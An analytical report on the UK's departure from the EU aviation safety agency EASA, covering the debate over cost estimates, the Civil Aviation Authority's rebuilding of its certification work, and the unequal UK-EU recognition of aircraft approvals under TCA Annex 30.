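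Shapps said that much of EASA's expertise was British and would gradually "need to come home". Simon Henley of the Royal Aeronautical Society had told MPs in 2017 that this seemed unlikely, because specialists at an international agency had little professional reason to move to a body with a smaller scope. British Airways' owner said the CAA lacked world-class knowledge and could not be ready in time, according to SHP's *UK to leave EU aviation safety regulator at end of 2020*. Shapps's argument also implied a weakness in the CAA, which would lack the best British specialists if they were in Cologne.

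One MP at the 2017 hearing raised another possible benefit, greater flexibility in making agreements with growing markets such as China. Everitt answered that British aerospace firms could already reach every market they wanted. The UK also did not need to leave EASA to gain this flexibility, since the four EFTA participants can make their own safety agreements with other countries.

Some pilots were pleased that the UK was leaving. In LGW Vulture's *UK to Leave EASA* (2020), a discussion on a pilots' forum, a few considered EASA's limits on crews' working hours dangerous and hoped the UK would replace them. Another contributor replied that the UK had been the strongest supporter of those limits in the working groups.

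### The case for staying

Manufacturers mainly wanted to keep a single approval for the whole European market. In October 2018 the European Scrutiny Committee warned that British products would need two sets of approvals under a bilateral agreement, even if the UK copied EU law (AIN, *UK Parliament Warns of Weakened Market Access Post-Brexit*, 2018). Everitt told MPs that EASA charged flat rates for certification work inside its system but charged firms in outside countries by the hour.

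Dealing with two regulators would burden some companies more than others. Katherine Bennett of Airbus UK said her company had not done much analysis of the cost. Airbus had sites in several EU countries and expected to keep its influence at EASA and obtain its certificates. She thought other parts of the sector had more to fear. Small British suppliers, for example, have no French or German sister companies to represent them.

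Airlines sided with the manufacturers. Willie Walsh, head of British Airways' parent group, told MPs there was "absolutely zero justification" for leaving the common system. Sophie Dekkers, easyJet's UK director, said that different rules in different countries would add complexity.

The second argument was about capacity. According to Everitt, few people in Europe could certify a new engine or aircraft, and EASA had brought that expertise together. Henley recalled that the move from national regulation to EASA took seven or eight years and that the agency still had a difficult start, although it could draw on experts from all the existing authorities. The CAA would have to rebuild with far fewer people.

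Haines doubted that the result would justify the effort. At best, he said, the UK would reproduce most of the European rules over a long period, and at worst it would create needless barriers to trade. Walulik likewise argued that no country makes aviation safety law independently, because all of them work from ICAO's minimum standards. Both made reasonable points about the content of the rules, but a government that objects to who makes them may still think it worth the expense to write similar ones itself.

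The UK could not keep the influence it had as an EU member. The Royal Aeronautical Society's article *Deep and special partnership with the EU must extend to civil aviation* suggested negotiating full membership or, failing that, the Swiss or Norwegian arrangement. However, a country outside the EU could not be a full member. The business committee accepted this in its March 2018 report but concluded that the UK would probably have more influence inside EASA without a vote than outside it, according to FlightGlobal's *UK lawmakers warn of serious impacts*.

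That judgement is plausible because EASA rarely votes on technical questions. But most of the evidence came from organisations that wanted the UK to stay, and none of them measured how much influence the non-voting states had.

By March 2020, some in the industry were less concerned with the principle than with what would follow. In *Brexit implications the United Kingdom and EASA* (2020), the business aviation trade body BBGA complained that the government appeared to have no specific strategy for aviation after Brexit.

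### What the £30 million estimate counted

After Shapps's interview, the Financial Times reported an industry estimate that a UK authority with all of EASA's expertise would take a decade to create and cost £30 million to £40 million a year, compared with a contribution to EASA of £1 million to £4 million. The article attributed the estimate only to "the industry", but most of the figures match earlier statements by ADS.

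| Figure | Likely origin | What it described |
|---|---|---|
| A decade | Jeegar Kakkad, ADS's chief economist, who said ten years; Everitt said five to ten | Time to rebuild certification capability at the CAA |
| £30 million a year | Everitt's evidence to MPs, November 2017 | 200 to 300 people to replicate EASA's work |
| £40 million a year | Unclear | Unclear |
| £1 million a year | Everitt's evidence to the Lords | Cost to the UK of belonging to EASA |
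| £4 million a year | Probably the £4.5 million mentioned at the November 2017 hearing | Payment by the UK government |

Everitt gave MPs no breakdown of the £30 million. Divided among 200 to 300 people, it comes to £100,000 to £150,000 each, which looks like the annual cost of employing specialists, including overheads. The figure probably excludes most one-off costs, such as new computer systems. He had earlier told the Lords that moving EASA's responsibilities to the CAA would cost "tens if not hundreds of millions", so ADS's figures varied widely.

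The estimate of the time needed was also imprecise. Everitt told MPs that it would take five to ten years "to even begin that process", while ADS said that rebuilding the CAA's capability would take that long. The Financial Times gave only the upper end of the range.

The two sums are not comparable. The £30 million to £40 million is the full cost of running a replacement, whoever pays for it, while the £1 million to £4 million is only public money, and sources disagree on that amount. Industry supplied about 70% of EASA's income, according to Bennett, and British firms paid part of that in fees. A new British regulator would also charge fees.

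Including the fees that British firms paid EASA narrows the gap between the cost of EASA and that of a British replacement. As a rough estimate, if the UK's public share was £4.5 million and the ratio of fees to public money was 70 to 30, as in EASA's whole budget, the firms would have paid £10.5 million and the total British payment would have been £15 million. On that assumption, a £30 million replacement would cost twice as much as EASA, whereas the published comparison implied a ratio of at least seven to one. The true figure depends on what British firms paid EASA, which neither ADS nor the government gave.

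The £30 million estimate was also too low because it left out the cost of delays and EASA's charges, which firms selling in both markets would have to pay on top of the CAA's. But ADS had priced the most ambitious plan, a full copy of EASA. Everitt described a cheaper alternative in which the UK would copy EU rules and the CAA would contract out its major work to EASA.

ADS was campaigning to stay, so its figures warrant some caution. But its basic claim was sound, because a country that leaves a shared regulator has to pay for specialists whose cost it used to share. The comparison in the Financial Times made the difference look larger than the evidence supported.

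### Was staying on offer?

EU law allowed the UK to stay in EASA after leaving the EU. The UK already belonged to the Chicago Convention, so under Article 129 of the EASA regulation it needed only a treaty with the EU on applying EU aviation law. In 2020 it was still applying all of that law under the transition arrangements. To stay, it would have had to keep applying it, adopt later changes and accept the EU court's authority over EASA's decisions.

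The EU's political position was much less welcoming. In January 2018, six weeks before May's speech, the European Commission's Brexit team showed member states slides on aviation. Starting from May's own conditions, the team concluded that the UK would leave EASA and need a bilateral safety agreement instead. In March the other EU leaders ruled out "cherry picking", meaning participation in the single market one sector at a time. May had compromised on the court's role in aviation, but she still intended to leave the single market and end free movement.

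The Commission was blunter two years later. On 15 January 2020, seven weeks before Shapps's interview, it presented slides to the member states that included the words "no participation in EASA" and "no mutual recognition". The slides, in *Internal EU27 preparatory discussions on the future relationship* (2020), carried a warning that their contents did not prejudge the talks. The Council of the European Union set out the formal mandate on 25 February in *Directives for the negotiation of a new partnership with the United Kingdom* (2020). According to the Department for Transport, the mandate allowed cooperation on aviation safety but not British participation in EASA.

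The Commission's objections went back to May's premiership, which Lord Whitty overlooked when he told the Lords that nothing had obviously changed since her time except the people at the top of the government. The government's explanation was also incomplete, because it cited the EU's mandate as a reason why participation was not possible, when the Commission had first reached that position by applying the UK's own conditions.

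No state has taken part in EASA without accepting EU aviation law. The four EFTA participants also accept free movement of people and much other EU law under their wider agreements. A commitment to adopt the aviation rules does not bring immediate entry. The Western Balkan countries had signed an agreement to bring their systems up to EASA's standards, but in 2018 the European Scrutiny Committee noted that they did not yet take part.

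In September 2020, Walulik still thought a compromise was possible. He proposed a special treaty that would bring EU safety rules into UK law and give the UK a non-voting place in EASA without subjecting it to the European Court of Justice, whose jurisdiction the government refused to accept. A joint committee would approve new rules, with adaptations and perhaps a right to opt out. The EFTA states already have joint committees and some adaptations, but a general right to opt out and a place in EASA outside the court's jurisdiction would both have been new. He modelled the treaty on the EU's aviation agreements with Mediterranean countries, but none of those countries takes part in EASA.

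The UK could probably not have obtained those terms. Whether it could have had Norway's terms for aviation alone is less clear. The law permitted them, but the Commission's slides suggested it would refuse, and Johnson's government never asked. The government also declined to extend the transition period, though an extension could have kept the UK under EASA's rules for up to two more years.

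## What did the UK regulator have to rebuild, and how well has it worked?

Because the government did not extend the transition period, the CAA had to be ready to approve and oversee aircraft designs by 1 January 2021. It met that deadline, and regulators in other countries still rate it highly. But in 2026 it was still hiring specialists to build up its certification work, and some customers complain of long delays. Ministers also promised more forward-looking rules, but most UK rules remain close to the EU's.

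### What moved on 1 January 2021

The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) continued to license pilots and inspect British airlines, as it had when the UK was in EASA. The table lists the main work it added, most of which appears in its *Annual Report & Accounts 2020/21* (2021).

| Function | What the CAA took on |
|---|---|
| State of Design | Certifying new British designs, following them in service and ordering repairs when a defect appears |
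| Design organisations | Approving and auditing the British firms that design aircraft, parts and modifications |
| Foreign designs | Deciding whether to accept a new foreign design onto the UK register, and how much of it to check |
| Foreign airlines | Issuing safety certificates to airlines that fly to the UK, and supporting a UK list of banned airlines |
| Foreign repair firms | Approving those that want to work on UK-registered aircraft |
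| Rulemaking | Developing safety policy and rules for ministers to enact, and publishing guidance on how to comply |

A foreign airline now needs two documents for commercial flights to the UK: a third-country operator certificate, which covers its safety, and a foreign carrier permit, which allows it to fly the service. David Kendrick, head of airline licensing at the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), told a business aviation conference that the CAA issued about 700 certificates and 10,000 permits in 2022. It had issued about 3,000 permits a year when it took over permits from the Department for Transport roughly seven years earlier. Kendrick attributed most of the increase to industry growth and only part to Brexit, according to Aviation Week's *UK Bizav Still Feeling Post-Brexit Pressures Despite Increased CAA Workrate*. The Civil Aviation Authority (2026) reported 13,660 permits in 2025/26.

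### How rules and approvals carried over

The European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 turned the EU regulations in force at the end of the transition period, including those on aviation, into UK law. Ministers then amended the UK copies to work in a single country. The UK version of the Basic Regulation still has a Chapter V headed "The European Union Aviation Safety Agency", but its Article 77 now gives the CAA the State of Design tasks that the EU's text gives to EASA.

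As a result, an engineer proving that a wing was strong enough faced the same requirements on 1 January as on 31 December. But when the EU changes one of its regulations, the UK copy stays the same unless ministers amend it too. The CAA set up a website with the UK versions because the EU's published texts were no longer a reliable guide to British law.

For up to two years, the UK also kept accepting EASA certificates, approvals and licences that were in effect on 31 December 2020, so the CAA did not have to replace all of them at once. FlightGlobal noted that the EU offered no equivalent for British pilots and engineers who worked on EU-registered aircraft.

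The two-year period spread out the work but created a second deadline at the end of 2022. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Annual Report & Accounts 2021/22* (2022) listed the expected surge of applications among the board's priorities for the following year. Kendrick said the CAA issued about 8,000 pilot licences and 5,000 engineering licences in 2022. It also processed 400 applications from airworthiness organisations outside the UK.

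### Rebuilding certification

In March 2020 the CAA said it was ready and able to take over all of EASA's responsibilities, according to Aerospace Testing International's *UK Civil Aviation Authority ready to take over from EASA after Brexit* (2020). Two and a half years earlier, the CAA's chief executive had said it would be misleading to call an independent system viable.

The pandemic began just as the CAA needed to recruit. Its regulatory income fell about 44% short of budget in 2020/21, and it froze all hiring for five months. The Department for Transport gave it £37 million to replace lost charges, about 29% of its £128 million total income that year. The CAA's chair, Sir Stephen Hillier, acknowledged that the fall in air traffic may have made the changeover easier, but he gave more credit to four years of preparation.

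The new State of Design team was in place on 31 December. The CAA had hired specialists, mostly for its airworthiness department, and expected their first certification work to come from private flying and from companies with new technologies. This was realistic, since France is the State of Design for Airbus airliners. By June 2021 the CAA had certified two types of balloon, whereas Grant Shapps had expected air taxis to be among the first aircraft it certified.

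One of the CAA's first major decisions after the UK left EASA was when to lift the UK's restrictions on the Boeing 737 MAX, which regulators had grounded after two fatal accidents. The UK could now make this decision itself, but the CAA still relied on exchanging data with Boeing, the US Federal Aviation Administration, EASA and the airlines that flew the aircraft. Richard Moriarty, then its chief executive, said it could not have decided without that exchange. The CAA reached the same decision as other regulators.

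The CAA needed its own agreements with other regulators because the EU's agreements had covered the UK only while it was in EASA. By mid-2021 the UK had safety agreements with the United States, Canada, Brazil, Japan and Singapore. The first three are the home countries of Boeing, Bombardier and Embraer. The agreements shorten validation, which allows a small team to deal with foreign designs. The Civil Aviation Authority's *CAA Growth Duty 2023* (2023) counted arrangements with eleven countries and blocs, including China and the EU.

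Aviation Week's London correspondent reported that the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) had rebuilt its State of Design capacity almost two decades after delegating the task (Osborne, in *UK Regulator Rebuilds State Of Design Capacity Post-Brexit*). Later documents suggest the rebuilding was far from finished. The CAA's *Minutes of the 580th Meeting Held on Wednesday 28th February 2024* (2024) record a discussion about "re-establishment" of its design and certification work, more than three years after the UK left EASA. The team wanted more staff and told the board that a pay supplement was critical for recruiting and keeping specialists, but the finance chief had not yet given the supplement final approval. The CAA also still intended to re-establish a board to oversee certification decisions, although it said every decision already received thorough review.

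The team spent most of its time on conventional aircraft rather than new technology. The same minutes show that the CAA was cutting back its routine airworthiness oversight for 18 months. When board members asked about safety, managers replied that the team would use the time to analyse several years of data and then aim its inspections at the greatest risks. That may be a better method, but having to cut one task to make room for another suggests that experienced staff were scarce.

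Certifying new kinds of aircraft and engines requires unusual skills, which is a particular problem for a regulator that is still rebuilding (Batey, in *UK Highlights Skills Challenge In Certifying New Flight Tech*). In January 2026 the CAA advertised for someone to coordinate a team of certification specialists, offering £78,000 to £82,000 plus a market supplement (Civil Aviation Authority's *Principal Design and Certification Specialist (Oversight)* (2026)). Another vacancy, which closed that July, was for an expert in airborne electronics to help in "establishing and delivering" the UK's State of Design responsibilities (Civil Aviation Authority's *Design & Certification Specialist*). Neither post offered visa sponsorship, so a French or German specialist at EASA could apply only with an existing right to work in the UK. This reduces the number of candidates, because much of Europe's expertise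 in the profession is in Cologne.

### What the certification team costs

The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) proposed two annual charges for April 2022, one for approved design organisations and one for the continuing oversight of type certificates. Only 12 respondents took part in its *CAA Statutory Charges Consultation 2022* (2021). The CAA went ahead with the design organisation charge as proposed but changed the one for type certificates.

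The accounts do not show how many people work in design and certification or what they cost. The team belongs to the safety and airspace group, which had an average of 852 full-time equivalent staff in 2025/26. The best available guide to cost is the pay in the job advertisements. Across the whole CAA, pensions, social security and other benefits add about 32% to wages. A specialist on £80,000 would therefore cost about £105,000 a year before any supplement, and a hundred would cost £10.5 million. This estimate excludes offices and computer systems, and junior staff would cost less.

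ADS estimated in 2017 that a full copy of EASA would need 200 to 300 people and £30 million a year. At £105,000 each, that many staff would now cost £21 million to £32 million. But they would make up between a quarter and a third of the CAA's safety and airspace group, which also oversees airlines, airports, pilots, drones and air traffic control. The CAA has probably built something much smaller and relies on other regulators for the rest.

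### What the rise in revenue shows

The CAA's group revenue rose from £142.3 million in 2021/22 to £221.8 million in 2025/26, an increase of 56%. Much of this was inflation. The CAA measures its charges against the consumer price index including housing costs (CPIH), which rose by 8.8%, 6.3%, 2.6% and 4.1% in the four years to September 2025. Together these come to about 23.5%:

1.088 × 1.063 × 1.026 × 1.041 ≈ 1.235

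In 2025/26 prices, the earlier revenue was therefore worth about £176 million. The real increase was about £46 million, or 26%.

That £46 million covers more than the cost of leaving EASA. In a written answer on 9 February 2026, *Civil Aviation Authority*, the transport minister Keir Mather (2026) explained why the CAA's staff and staff costs had grown since 2017. He cited the rulemaking, oversight and State of Design functions that had come back from EASA, but also the regulation of spaceflight, taken on in 2021, and work on drones, air taxis and hydrogen engines. The CAA had also expanded its teams for economic regulation and consumer enforcement, airspace modernisation, cyber security and the environment, along with the back-office staff who support them.

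The accounts for the last two years show how much of the CAA's business has little to do with EASA.

| Part of the CAA | Revenue 2024/25 (£m) | Revenue 2025/26 (£m) | Average staff 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and airspace regulation | 93.1 | 103.8 | 852 |
| Consumers and markets | 20.4 | 25.6 | 128 |
| Aviation security | 16.3 | 16.2 | 138 |
| Space regulation | 7.7 | 8.6 | 58 |
| CAA International (consultancy) | 8.6 | 7.1 | 51 |
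| En route air traffic services | 25.0 | 28.0 | None listed |
| Miscellaneous services | 34.1 | 32.6 | 455 |

Safety and airspace regulation, which includes certification, brought in less than half of the revenue. Consumers and markets revenue grew fastest in the last year, partly because of Heathrow's plans for a third runway. Even if all the space revenue was new since 2021/22, other revenue still rose by at least £37 million in real terms. The accounts do not show how much of that increase came from EASA's former work and how much from the rest of the minister's list.

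The choice of starting year also distorts the comparison. The 2021/22 financial year began three months after the UK left EASA, so its revenue already paid for the first certification specialists. Growth measured from that year therefore excludes this initial spending. The year was also unusual because the industry was still recovering from the pandemic and the CAA had frozen its general charges.

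Aviation Week reported that the CAA's headcount rose from about 1,200 to 1,550 in the three years to March 2023. In its latest accounts, the CAA said its capacity had grown by about 42% since 2020 because of growth in the sector, innovation and EU exit, but it didn't rank these causes. The timing suggests that leaving EASA was an important cause, since much of the hiring took place around the two Brexit deadlines. But the CAA also became the space regulator in the middle of that period, which may explain some of the hiring.

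The CAA says its charges to customers are 4.5% lower in real terms than in 2020, so firms have not paid for all this through higher general charges. The industry has grown, the CAA has cut some costs, and the government gives it grants for work on new technology. Design firms may have done worse than this average, because the CAA's published figures for general price increases exclude new charges, such as the annual charge for design organisations.

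### The safety audit and the 2023 review

The best outside evidence on the CAA's competence comes from ICAO, whose auditors check whether a country has the laws, staff and procedures to meet ICAO's minimum standards. The CAA's board wanted to score at least 95% on the parts of the 2022 audit that concerned the CAA. The Department for Transport's *Civil Aviation Authority review* (2023) called the outcome "outstanding" and said it placed the CAA among the best safety regulators in the world.

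The audit is good evidence because ICAO applies the same questions to every country and the UK no longer had EASA to do part of the work. However, it tests whether a regulator can meet minimum standards, not how long a manufacturer waits for a certificate or whether the service is worth its price. EASA assesses the CAA's competence separately for the purposes of the TCA.

Jeremy Newman led the 2023 review, part of a government programme to examine public bodies. He consulted foreign regulators, British companies and private pilots, and concluded that the CAA's performance on safety and security was "exemplary". He also reported that foreign regulators, among others, thought it had handled the departure from EASA well. They suggested that the CAA could now be more responsive because it no longer needed other countries' agreement to make decisions, and that this could help it regulate new technologies.

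The companies that needed decisions from the CAA were less impressed. They consistently told the review that slow decisions held back investment. The problem was worst for firms with emerging technologies, which often cannot earn revenue until the regulator approves their product. They described delays to licences, approvals and certification, and said it was often unclear what information the CAA wanted or when it would decide. The foreign regulators had seen an opportunity in this same field, but while they are good judges of the CAA's technical competence, they do not have to wait for its approvals.

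Some of the delay was unrelated to EASA. Newman found that many of the CAA's processes still relied on spreadsheets, PDF forms and paper, and that the CAA had expected to take ten years to modernise its computer systems. He recommended that the CAA publish a timetable for every significant regulatory process by September 2023 and move services online faster. The CAA spent £17.2 million on modernisation over the three years to March 2026.

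### Complaints about delay

At the March 2023 conference Alex Durand, who ran the charter company SaxonAir, said that everyone, including the CAA, had "over-performed" with too few resources, but that it was not enough and the industry was losing customers. Two years later, the same trade body's annual conference covered certification delays, and its chair appeared there with a CAA director. Aviation Week headlined its report *CAA, BBGA Team Up To Tackle Post-Brexit Certification Delays* (Batey, 2025). The CAA's involvement suggests that it saw some merit in the complaints.

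The CAA attributes some of the delays to applicants. Its certification managers told the board in 2024 that many companies with new products had never worked in a regulated industry, and that some had not finished a design or built a prototype to test, according to the board's minutes. These problems do not explain the delays to business jets and other conventional aircraft, for which final approval of a modification could take several years, according to the same minutes.

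Most of the CAA's published service figures have improved. In 2025/26 it processed 99% of applications for pilot and air traffic services licences within its published times. It missed the 90% target for maintenance engineers' applications, even simple ones that needed no technical assessment. The CAA blamed this on a rush before 31 December 2025, the deadline for reactivating certain licences after the UK's exit from the EU. Formal complaints about the CAA fell by a quarter to 83, and it upheld 40 of them in full or in part, including ten about slow processing.

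These figures cover the service centre that handles licences and paperwork for individual aircraft. The centre does not approve new designs or major modifications, so the figures do not resolve the argument about certification. A fair test would compare how long the CAA and EASA take to decide on similar modifications after receiving a complete application.

### What accident figures can show

British airlines' safety record shows no sign that leaving EASA has made flying more dangerous. According to the CAA's accounts, UK operators had no fatal accidents on passenger flights in large aeroplanes between 2023 and 2025. The last was in 1999, when a Boeing 757 landed heavily at Girona in Spain and one person died. The EU created EASA three years later, so UK operators had no such accidents either while the UK was in the agency or after it left.

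Fatal accidents are so rare that a few years without one are only weak evidence that safety hasn't declined since the UK left EASA. Suppose the risk is 0.1 fatal accidents per million flights and British airlines make a million flights a year. Over five years, the expected number of fatal accidents is 0.5, and the chance of having none is about 61%. If leaving EASA had doubled the risk, the expected number would be 1, and the chance of having none would still be about 37%.

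Helicopter figures have the opposite problem. A single fatal accident in March 2022 pushed the three-year rate for large passenger helicopters above three per million flights, where it stayed until 2024 before falling to zero. In that accident, downwash from a Sikorsky S-92A landing at a hospital in Plymouth killed a pedestrian. Nothing about the accident suggests a link with certification or EASA.

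Private flying has more accidents, including six fatal ones in aeroplanes in 2025, but the CAA considers the long-term rate stable. Loss of control in flight remains the main cause. A change of design regulator would take years to affect these numbers, because almost every aircraft in service has a certificate from before 2021 or from a foreign authority. Inspection findings and defect reports would probably reveal a weakness earlier.

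### Has the UK used its freedom?

Soon after the UK left EASA, Hillier argued that flexibility could be a "powerful advantage" in setting standards for new kinds of aircraft. The obvious place to try this was the electric air taxi, which takes off vertically like a helicopter and had no internationally recognised safety standard. But in June 2022 the CAA adopted EASA's standard. The trade publication AIN called this a turnaround in post-Brexit policy in *UK Adopts EASA's Special Conditions Approach to Certifying VTOL Aircraft* (2022).

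The decision made commercial sense. Vertical Aerospace, the British company developing the four-passenger VX4, wanted UK and European certificates at the same time. If the CAA had written a different standard, the company would have had to prove its design against two sets of requirements. The EU is also a much larger market than the UK.

The CAA has since looked for partners beyond Europe. In June 2025 it signed a plan with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States to make it simpler to certify air taxis and accept one another's approvals. The CAA aims to have rules for commercial flights in place by the end of 2028. If the five countries settle on requirements that differ from EASA's, the CAA may have to choose between the two sets, or manufacturers may have to meet both.

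The UK has made more of its own decisions on drones. Since 1 January 2026, anyone who flies a drone of 100 grams or more outdoors has had to pass an online theory test. This is stricter than the previous threshold of 250 grams, the weight at which the EU generally starts to require a test. The number of people with the necessary ID rose by 28% to about 603,000 in the year to March 2026, probably in large part because of the lower threshold. New UK class labels, which tell buyers where they may fly a drone, also came in on 1 January and closely follow the EU's categories.

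Commercial drone operators may gain more. The CAA wants flights beyond the pilot's sight to be routine by 2027, and in early 2026 Amazon began delivering parcels by drone around Darlington, with up to ten flights an hour. But national authorities in EASA states can also authorise such flights. The risk assessment method the CAA now uses for them came from an international group of regulators, and EASA states use it too.

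Private pilots had reason to expect the most benefit from leaving EASA, since the CAA had long thought some European rules too burdensome for light aircraft. In 2021 it asked them which rules to cut, and it has since simplified their licences. Even so, some told the 2023 review that the CAA should not depart from EASA's rules without explaining why.

In November 2025, five years after the separation, EU and UK officials found mainly editorial differences between their two sets of rules, though they also noted emerging divergence in air traffic management, according to the minutes of the EU-UK Specialised Committee's meeting. The UK has therefore paid for an independent rulemaking system and so far used it mostly to keep its rules similar to the EU's. Some of this similarity is deliberate, because exporters want common standards. But the UK's procedures have also slowed change, since the CAA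 can recommend a regulation but ministers have to make it.

The government wants to change that with the Civil Aviation (Consumer Protection and Regulatory Reform) Bill. Board minutes from spring 2026 record that an aviation bill would be in the King's Speech, the government's annual list of planned laws (Civil Aviation Authority, 2026). The bill was before Parliament in July, when the *CAA Growth Duty report 2026* (Civil Aviation Authority, 2026) explained that it would let the CAA make regulations itself within a framework agreed with the government. The CAA could then respond faster to new technology. It could also copy EASA's amendments sooner, which many manufacturers would value more than the freedom to depart from them.

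## How do the UK and the EU recognise each other's aircraft approvals now?

The aviation safety title of the Trade and Cooperation Agreement (TCA) lets the UK and the EU rely on each other's approvals of aircraft designs and factories, but the terms for designs are unequal. The UK accepts many EASA-approved changes to aircraft without reviewing them, while EASA reviews the British equivalents before it approves them. There is no mutual recognition for repair firms, pilots' licences, simulators or air traffic services.

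### The treaty, the annex and the procedures

The title contains general duties, such as promptly telling the other side about a safety investigation that concerns both. It also lets the two sides add annexes on particular fields. According to EASA's page about the agreement, the only one so far is Annex 30, on airworthiness and environmental certification. The environmental part deals with noise, fuel venting and engine emissions.

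During the negotiations, the UK Government's *DRAFT Annexes to Civil Aviation Safety Agreement* proposed terms for "reciprocal acceptance" in initial airworthiness, which covers the approval of new designs and products. The final Annex 30 is reciprocal for minor changes, minor repairs and factories, but not for most larger changes. ADS called the design terms "asymmetrical, at least in the short to medium-term" in *We got there*, its summary of the deal.

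Annex 30 sets out which approvals each side accepts. The procedures for accepting them are in a separate 70-page document, EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, which the agency and the CAA signed on 17 May 2021. The UK CAA (2026) lists a revised version, dated 22 October 2026, that adds paragraphs to the sections on general matters, design approvals and export.

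The two authorities run the procedures through a Certification Oversight Board, which they chair jointly. It met twice in 2021 and has met about once a year since. When specialists at EASA and the CAA cannot agree on a technical point, they pass it up to their managers, then to the board and finally to the Specialised Committee, which the European Commission and the Department for Transport chair. If the disagreement is about the meaning of a rule, the authority that owns the rule decides. Either authority can end the procedures on 60 days' notice, though certificates already issued under them would stay valid.

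According to EASA, design approvals that it or a firm with its authority had issued by the end of 2020 remained valid in both the UK and the EU after that. These included some much older British approvals, because EU law had treated modifications the CAA approved before September 2003 as if EASA had issued them. But British design firms lost their EASA organisation approvals, and their new work came under the CAA.

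### What each side accepts

Under Annex 30, acceptance means that one authority treats the other's approval as its own, without reviewing it or issuing a certificate. Validation ends with the second authority issuing its own certificate, and can be streamlined or technical. In a streamlined validation, the second authority studies the design only to understand it and relies on the first for proof that the design meets the requirements. In a technical validation, the second authority can also examine parts of that proof itself.

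The form of recognition depends on the size of the change. A minor change has no appreciable effect on things like the aircraft's weight, strength, reliability or handling. All other changes are major. A major change is also significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or undermines the assumptions behind the original certificate. Stretching a fuselage would normally be significant, while many new cabin layouts are major but not significant. The authority that first approves a major change decides whether it is significant.

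Article 10 of Annex 30 lists the approvals that need validation, and Article 13 lists those each side accepts. The table combines both lists with the rules on production.

| Approval | EASA approval used in the UK | CAA approval used in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | CAA carries out a technical validation but accepts certain manuals unchecked | EASA carries out a technical validation |
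| Significant major change or supplemental type certificate | Streamlined validation as a rule | Technical validation, unless both authorities agree to streamline it |
| Non-significant major change or supplemental type certificate | Accepted | Technical validation, unless both authorities agree to streamline it |
| Minor change | Accepted | Accepted |
| Major repair design | Accepted | Technical validation, unless both authorities agree to streamline it |
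| Minor repair design | Accepted | Accepted |
| Standard equipment, such as radios, with its own approval | Accepted | Technical validation, unless both authorities agree to streamline it |
| Factory approval | Recognised for product categories made in the EU on 31 December 2020 | Recognised for product categories made in the UK on 31 December 2020 |
| Release certificate for new parts | EASA Form 1 accepted | CAA Form 1 accepted |

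The CAA has to validate a new Airbus or a new EU engine, and EASA has to validate a new British aircraft. The asymmetry mainly affects changes, repairs and equipment, which airlines need more often than new types of aircraft.

Recognition also extends to aircraft in service. When an airworthiness directive requires a repair, a firm can propose another way to make the aircraft safe. If EASA approves the alternative for an EU design, it counts as approved in the UK too, provided the CAA has adopted the directive unchanged. EASA decides separately whether to approve British alternatives, but it must give the CAA's decision full consideration.

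These terms let British airlines fit an EASA-approved modification without paying for a second approval, and they leave the CAA, which has struggled to recruit certification specialists, with less to review. But they burden British firms that design modifications, repairs and equipment for aircraft on EU registers.

The UK has also relied on EASA in areas where the table does not require it to. Special UK rules apply to some aircraft already in service, and manufacturers must supply data showing how their aircraft can comply. In *UK Part 26 Compliance for non-UK TC and STC Holders* (2025), the CAA told the industry that it would accept EASA's findings on this data for EU designs. A regulator with limited staff has good reason to do this when the two sets of rules are nearly identical.

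### One cabin modification, approved on either side

A firm in France might design a new cabin layout for an airliner of a type that the CAA has already validated. If the change is major but not significant, the firm obtains a supplemental type certificate from EASA, and a British airline can then use the design on a UK-registered aircraft. The firm does not apply to the CAA, so it does not have to prepare a second data package, pay a validation fee or wait for validation. An extra step is likely only if the aircraft's manufacturer makes the change itself and the UK's copy of the type certificate needs updating, in which case the manufacturer applies to the CAA for an administrative update.

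If a British firm designs the same layout for a French-registered aircraft, it needs approval from both authorities. The 2021 procedures set out these steps:

1. The firm applies to the CAA for a supplemental type certificate. It can wait for the result before going to EASA, or ask EASA to begin validation while the CAA is still at work.
2. It applies to EASA through the CAA. The CAA checks that the change falls under Annex 30, that the firm has chosen the right form of validation and that its data package is complete.
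3. The firm sends EASA the package. This includes a description of the change, the CAA certificate and the requirements behind it, any changes to the flight manual or maintenance limits, and a statement from the CAA that the design meets EASA's requirements. The firm can send some items later if they do not exist yet.
4. EASA has 20 working days to check the package and ask for anything missing.
5. EASA reviews the design. It settles which EU requirements apply and whether it needs to check any of the evidence itself.
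6. Once the CAA has confirmed compliance and the firm has paid EASA's fees, EASA issues its own certificate.

The procedures do not give the amount of the fee. If EASA still charges outside firms by the hour, as ADS told MPs in 2017, the cost of a technical validation may be hard to predict.

The time also depends on the type of validation. If both authorities agree to a streamlined one, EASA has 20 working days from receiving a complete application to study the design and another 15 to issue the certificate, a total of 35 working days, or seven weeks. If EASA asks for missing information on the last day allowed, the total rises to 55 working days plus the time the firm takes to reply. A meeting about a complicated design can add more time. A streamlined validation normally starts only after the CAA has finished its own work.

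A technical validation, the default for this British modification, has no overall time limit. The applicant proposes a timetable and tries to get both authorities to agree to it. The lack of a limit can be a serious disadvantage for a British firm competing with a French one, because an airline has to plan when to take an aircraft out of service.

In both examples, the workshop that fits the cabin needs a maintenance approval valid for the aircraft's register, because Annex 30 does not cover maintenance. EASA's certificate for the British design also applies in the four participating EFTA states. A British minor change that EASA accepts without issuing a certificate is valid in those states only if they choose to accept it, as Norway did in January 2021.

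### How much EASA checks

A technical validation can be brief, because EASA may decide after reading the application that it needs no further evidence and issue the certificate at once. For a routine cabin layout, the British firm's disadvantage could then be some paperwork, a fee and a short wait.

A full review has four stages. EASA first gets an overview of the project, usually at a meeting of no more than two days, and chooses a team. The team then studies the design in detail and settles the EU requirements. Next, it lists the subjects that need closer attention and writes a work plan. Finally, the two authorities confirm that the design complies. EASA checks reports or attends tests on the subjects it has kept for itself, and the CAA handles the others.

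The procedures limit what EASA may put on its list. It can list an item for using new technology, but the technology must be new to EASA as a whole, not just to the engineers on the project. Other grounds include an unconventional use of the aircraft, a known danger in similar designs, and a substantial difference between UK and EU standards. Once EASA has accepted a method of proving compliance, the CAA can expect it to accept the same method in later projects.

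British designers therefore benefit when UK rules stay close to the EU's. Each substantial difference gives EASA a reason to look more closely at a British design, and may force the firm to run another test or change the design.

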